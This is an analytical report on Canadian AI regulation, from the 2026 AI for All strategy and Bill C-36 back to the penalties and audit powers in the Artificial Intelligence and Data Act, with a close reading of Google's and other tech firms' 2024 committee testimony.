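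Evan Solomon is now the responsible minister, with a new portfolio for AI and digital innovation. OpenMedia's *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* reported that the government's slogan for regulation was "light, tight, right", and complained that industry had dominated the process. A House of Commons committee, the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, took up AI regulation again, and Solomon appeared before it in February 2026.

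The government released its national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Its first pillar is protecting Canadians, on the premise that people will adopt AI more confidently if they trust it (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026, *Canada's AI for All Strategy*). CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, welcomed some of the commitments but called the strategy "legally thin". The clinic wants an enforceable law with duties that vary by risk, which is closer to AIDA than to anything the government has since proposed.

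The government is legislating piece by piece. On 15 June Solomon tabled Bill C-36, the privacy bill, which includes rights concerning automated decisions, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). The same article cites law professor Michael Geist's estimate that the bill would not take effect until about 2030. Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) reported that Parliament had still not decided on the bill in mid-September. The government also plans a powerful new regulator for online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*.

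Chhabra told senators in May that Canada's approach was becoming "more akin to" the British one, with separate work on privacy, online harms and AI in transportation. He did not rule out a general law to fill gaps. This approach partly resembles what Patell recommended in 2024. She wanted sector regulators to apply a general Act, but Canada has kept the sector work and dropped the Act, which is closer to Foster's position than to Google's. The resemblance does not show that Google persuaded anyone, since other countries were moving the same way and AIDA had already died for unrelated reasons.

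The technology industry still favours the sector model. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, told the government's strategy consultation that existing regulators should continue to lead in their fields, with a small coordinating body instead of a "super-regulator". This is the association's position and should not be read as Google's.

Google Canada's recent submissions have been about other matters. Reevely (2026) reported in *Keep police out of our tech stack, Google asks MPs* that in May 2026 the company asked MPs to change Bill C-22, on police access to digital records, so that the government could not order companies to alter their products. The following month Patell returned to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology to discuss online fraud, including scam advertisements with a fake Prime Minister Mark Carney. She asked for more information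 sharing, incentives for platforms to act early, and public education. When an MP pressed her for a standard response time to reports of fraudulent ads, she warned that rigid time frames could lead to "over-blocking" and penalise legitimate advertisers.

In discussing advertising fraud, Patell again preferred flexible duties to fixed ones, urged Canada to join an international effort (this time a system for exchanging fraud signals), and mentioned the United Kingdom, which already takes part. But neither she nor Google Canada is known to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether Canada should still have a general AI law, so her 2024 testimony remains the latest known account of Google's position on that question.

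## What did Google say about penalties and enforcement?

Patell said much less about penalties than about scope. She left them out of her opening statement and addressed them only when the Conservative MP Brad Vis asked every company about AIDA's largest fine. She was right that criminal penalties were unusual in a law on AI, but Europe had already agreed on larger fines. Her other objection concerned audits rather than the fines Vis had asked about.

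### The fines and the offences

Section 29 of the bill let the cabinet create administrative penalties, which do not require a criminal trial, but gave no amounts for them. The other fines could only follow a conviction in court. AGORA's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), a copy of the original text in a database of AI laws, has the same maximums as the summary by Charland and colleagues:

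| Who and how | Breaking the Act's duties (s. 30) | General offences (ss. 38 and 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Company, on indictment | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue | $25 million or 5% of gross global revenue |
| Company, on summary conviction | $5 million or 2% | $20 million or 4% |
| Individual, on indictment | Fine set by the court | Fine set by the court, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
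| Individual, on summary conviction | $50,000 | $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

Indictment is the procedure for more serious cases. For a company, the limit was whichever of the two figures was greater.

Section 30 did not require guilty intent. A company that sold hiring software without testing its safeguards would have committed an offence even if the software never hurt anyone. It could avoid conviction by proving due diligence, or reasonable care to comply.

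The general offences required a guilty state of mind and applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. Under section 38, a person could not possess or use personal information to build or run an AI system if they knew or believed the information came from an offence. For example, a developer could not train a model on medical records it believed hackers had stolen. The prosecution would not have to show that anyone was harmed.

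Section 39 made it an offence to release a system that the person knew was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm, or substantial damage to property, if that harm or damage then occurred. Being reckless about the danger also counted. For example, a company would commit the offence if its own tests showed that its chatbot was likely to push some users towards suicide, it released the chatbot anyway, and a user came to serious harm. The section separately covered releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss followed.

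Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of US$307.4 billion for 2023. A fine of 5% of that would be about US$15.4 billion, roughly a fifth of its profit that year, and a fine of 3% would be about US$9.2 billion. These are maximums, and a judge could have set a far smaller fine. The percentages applied to the revenue of the "person" convicted, so the limit might have been much lower if prosecutors had charged a Canadian subsidiary instead of the parent.

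The merged text by Austin and colleagues shows that the minister's amendments did not change any of these penalty clauses. But section 30 punished breaches of "sections 6 to 12", which the amendments rewrote, so it would have become an offence to release a general-purpose system without an outside assessment, or to fail to tell people that they were talking to a machine when they could easily think otherwise. Section 30 was probably the more realistic worry for a company like Google, which could breach one of these duties without knowing or intending it. Vis asked only about section 40, which set the higher fines.

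### Was the fine unusual?

Vis first asked Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services whether she knew of any other AI legislation with a fine of up to 5% of global revenue. Foster did not, and neither did Meta's Rachel Curran. Amanda Craig of Microsoft also said no, "especially for the criminal provisions", and added that she knew of no other OECD country taking that approach. Patell then said, "No, we're not aware of anyone else taking that approach." She could have meant the size of the fine, the use of criminal law, or both.

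If she meant the size of the penalties, the EU's AI Act is a clear counterexample. Negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, and the member states' ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, five days before the hearing. It set fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties. On Alphabet's 2023 revenue, 7% would be about US$21.5 billion. Canada's bill had the same 3% maximum for ordinary duties.

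The EU Act was not yet in force, so a witness could truthfully say that no existing AI law had such a fine. But that answer would be very narrow, because Craig had already compared AIDA with the EU Act, and Curran had called the European law the most stringent proposal in the world.

For small companies, AIDA's maximum fine was harsher than the EU Act's, though none of the four companies raised this. Because the higher of AIDA's two figures applied, a start-up with $10 million in revenue could in theory have faced a $25 million fine. The EU Act applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized companies, so a European start-up of similar size would face at most 7% of its turnover.

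Patell's answer is much easier to defend if she meant criminal law. The EU Act provides for administrative fines and creates no criminal offences or prison terms. A criminal conviction damages a company's reputation more than an administrative fine does, and AIDA's general offences could have sent individual managers to prison. Foster warned that criminal enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on innovation, especially if the requirements were unclear. That worry was reasonable for section 30, since AIDA set no minimum level of harm for the risks a company had to reduce. It is less convincing for section 39, which required serious harm and at least recklessness.

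Criminal procedure also protects the accused, because prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, while a regulator usually needs less proof to impose an administrative fine. Google might therefore have paid fines more often under a law with only administrative fines. Patell did not say which she would prefer, and she did not ask MPs to remove the offences or lower the maximum penalty.

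AIDA's top fine also matched the maximum in Bill C-27's privacy act. That maximum was $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and a court could impose it only after a prosecution, according to Charland and colleagues. In her opening statement, Patell supported privacy reform and did not object to its penalties. Media in Canada's *What’s inside the new federal privacy regulations* reported that the government described the fines as among the strongest in the G7.

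### "A likelihood to contravene"

Patell then told Vis that "the test is also a likelihood to contravene", which went beyond what Google usually saw. No such test appears in section 30 or sections 38 to 40 of either version of the Act. It would be alarming as a test for fines, because a court could punish a company for something it had not done. Section 39 does use the word "likely", but to describe the chance that a system will cause harm, and the harm must then occur.

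The phrase comes from the rules on audits. In the 2022 text, the minister could order an audit only with reasonable grounds to believe that a company *had* broken the rules. The amended section 15, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published, gave this power to the Commissioner and extended it to a company that "has contravened or is likely to contravene" them. (The original bill did use similar words in section 26, on when the minister could pass information to another regulator.)

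Patell was therefore describing a real change, but the question was about a different part of the Act. She may have been thinking of enforcement as a whole. An audit is much less serious than a fine, though the company had to pay for any audit the Commissioner ordered, whether it audited itself or hired an independent auditor.

There is a good case for early audits. If a company is about to release a medical advice tool without testing it, an audit that has to wait for a breach would come only after patients are using the tool. But "likely" leaves room for judgment, and an official could be too quick to predict a breach. The requirement for reasonable grounds offers some protection. Patell did not say whether she would have accepted the wider test for audits alone.

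### What the Commissioner could inspect

During an audit, the Commissioner could enter any place except a home, use the computers there, copy data, remove things for examination and test the AI system. The amended text did not mention a warrant. It also let the Commissioner demand personal information and confidential business information.

"Entering" a place included connecting to it remotely. If the place was not open to the public, the Commissioner could connect only with the knowledge of the owner or person in charge, and for no longer than the audit required. The Commissioner did not need their consent, so a company could not stop the connection simply by objecting.

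Meta objected to the Commissioner's power to access companies' data remotely, which Patell did not mention. Curran told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the Commissioner could do this "without any concern for privacy or protection of that data". She later called the power unprecedented, even in countries that are not liberal democracies.

Curran had reason to worry about such a broad power, but she overstated her case. The amendments required the Commissioner to protect confidential business information and limited the sharing of personal information with other regulators. They gave less detail on how the Commissioner should protect users' personal data while holding it. As for precedent, the EU Act as adopted also lets authorities carry out some inspections remotely.

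Vis was more worried about who would control the Commissioner. He suggested that the Commissioner report to Parliament, because the industry minister's department was responsible for both promoting the economy and protecting people from harmful AI. Curran liked the idea, Foster had no strong view, and Patell did not answer before Vis moved on to a question about children.

Under the amendments, the Commissioner would still work inside the department but would have to refuse the minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The minister would keep the power to order a company to fix a problem or withdraw a system.

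The amendments left at least one drafting gap. Section 30 made it an offence for anyone carrying out a "regulated activity" to obstruct the minister, people acting for the minister, or an independent auditor. The amendments deleted the definition of "regulated activity" and gave the audit power to the Commissioner, whom section 30 did not name. A company accused of obstructing an audit could have argued that the offence no longer applied, and the committee would have needed to fix this.

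### Masse on trust and compensation

Brian Masse of the NDP told the companies that MPs could either trust a somewhat vague bill or trust the industry without a law. He then listed fines and settlements the same companies had paid abroad, including Facebook's US$5 billion penalty in the United States in 2019, a European privacy fine of almost US$900 million against Amazon, and a US$20 million American settlement over Microsoft's handling of children's data. He asked whether Canadians had received anything in these cases, and the Amazon, Meta and Microsoft witnesses could not tell him.

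Masse argued that Canadians use the same products and face the same risks as Americans, but get less when something goes wrong because their laws are weaker. He thought Canadians therefore got too little in return for trusting the companies. In 2020, for example, Facebook paid a C$9 million penalty to settle a Canadian case about misleading privacy claims, a tiny fraction of what it paid in the United States.

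Facebook's US$5 billion fine, however, went to the US Treasury, so it did not compensate American users either. Google's US$700 million antitrust settlement over its app store, which Masse also mentioned, supports his argument better because US$630 million of it was for consumers.

Masse then told Google's Will DeVries that the company had been "fined $5 billion" for secretly tracking people who thought they were browsing privately, and asked whether Canadians would be compensated. According to the court record, US$5 billion was the minimum the plaintiffs sought when they sued in 2020, not a fine. The case, *Brown v. Google*, was a private class action in California about Chrome's Incognito mode. The two sides reached a preliminary settlement in December 2023, but its terms became public only in April 2024, after the hearing. Google agreed to delete or de-identify billions of browsing records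 and change some of its practices. It paid no damages to the class, whose members could still sue individually.

DeVries did not correct the figure. He said he was not aware of the settlement applying outside the United States, but that Google had changed Incognito everywhere. He said the changes made it clearer to users how Incognito worked but did not alter how it worked. When Masse suggested that Americans had been compensated because their legal system had dealt with the case, DeVries replied that the settlement came from private litigation and was not based on the kind of privacy law in Bill C-27. The distinction is fair, though the plaintiffs did rely on wiretapping and privacy claims.

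His answer partly supports Masse's argument even without the US$5 billion. Canadian users got clearer wording because Americans had sued and Google chose to apply the change worldwide, but Canadians had no guarantee that it would do so again.

AIDA would not have solved the compensation problem, however. Its fines would have gone to the government, and unlike the privacy act in the same bill, it gave injured people no new right to sue. Masse had a strong argument for a law with penalties large enough to deter these companies, but if he wanted Canadians to be compensated for harm caused by AI, MPs would have had to add a provision for that to the Act.
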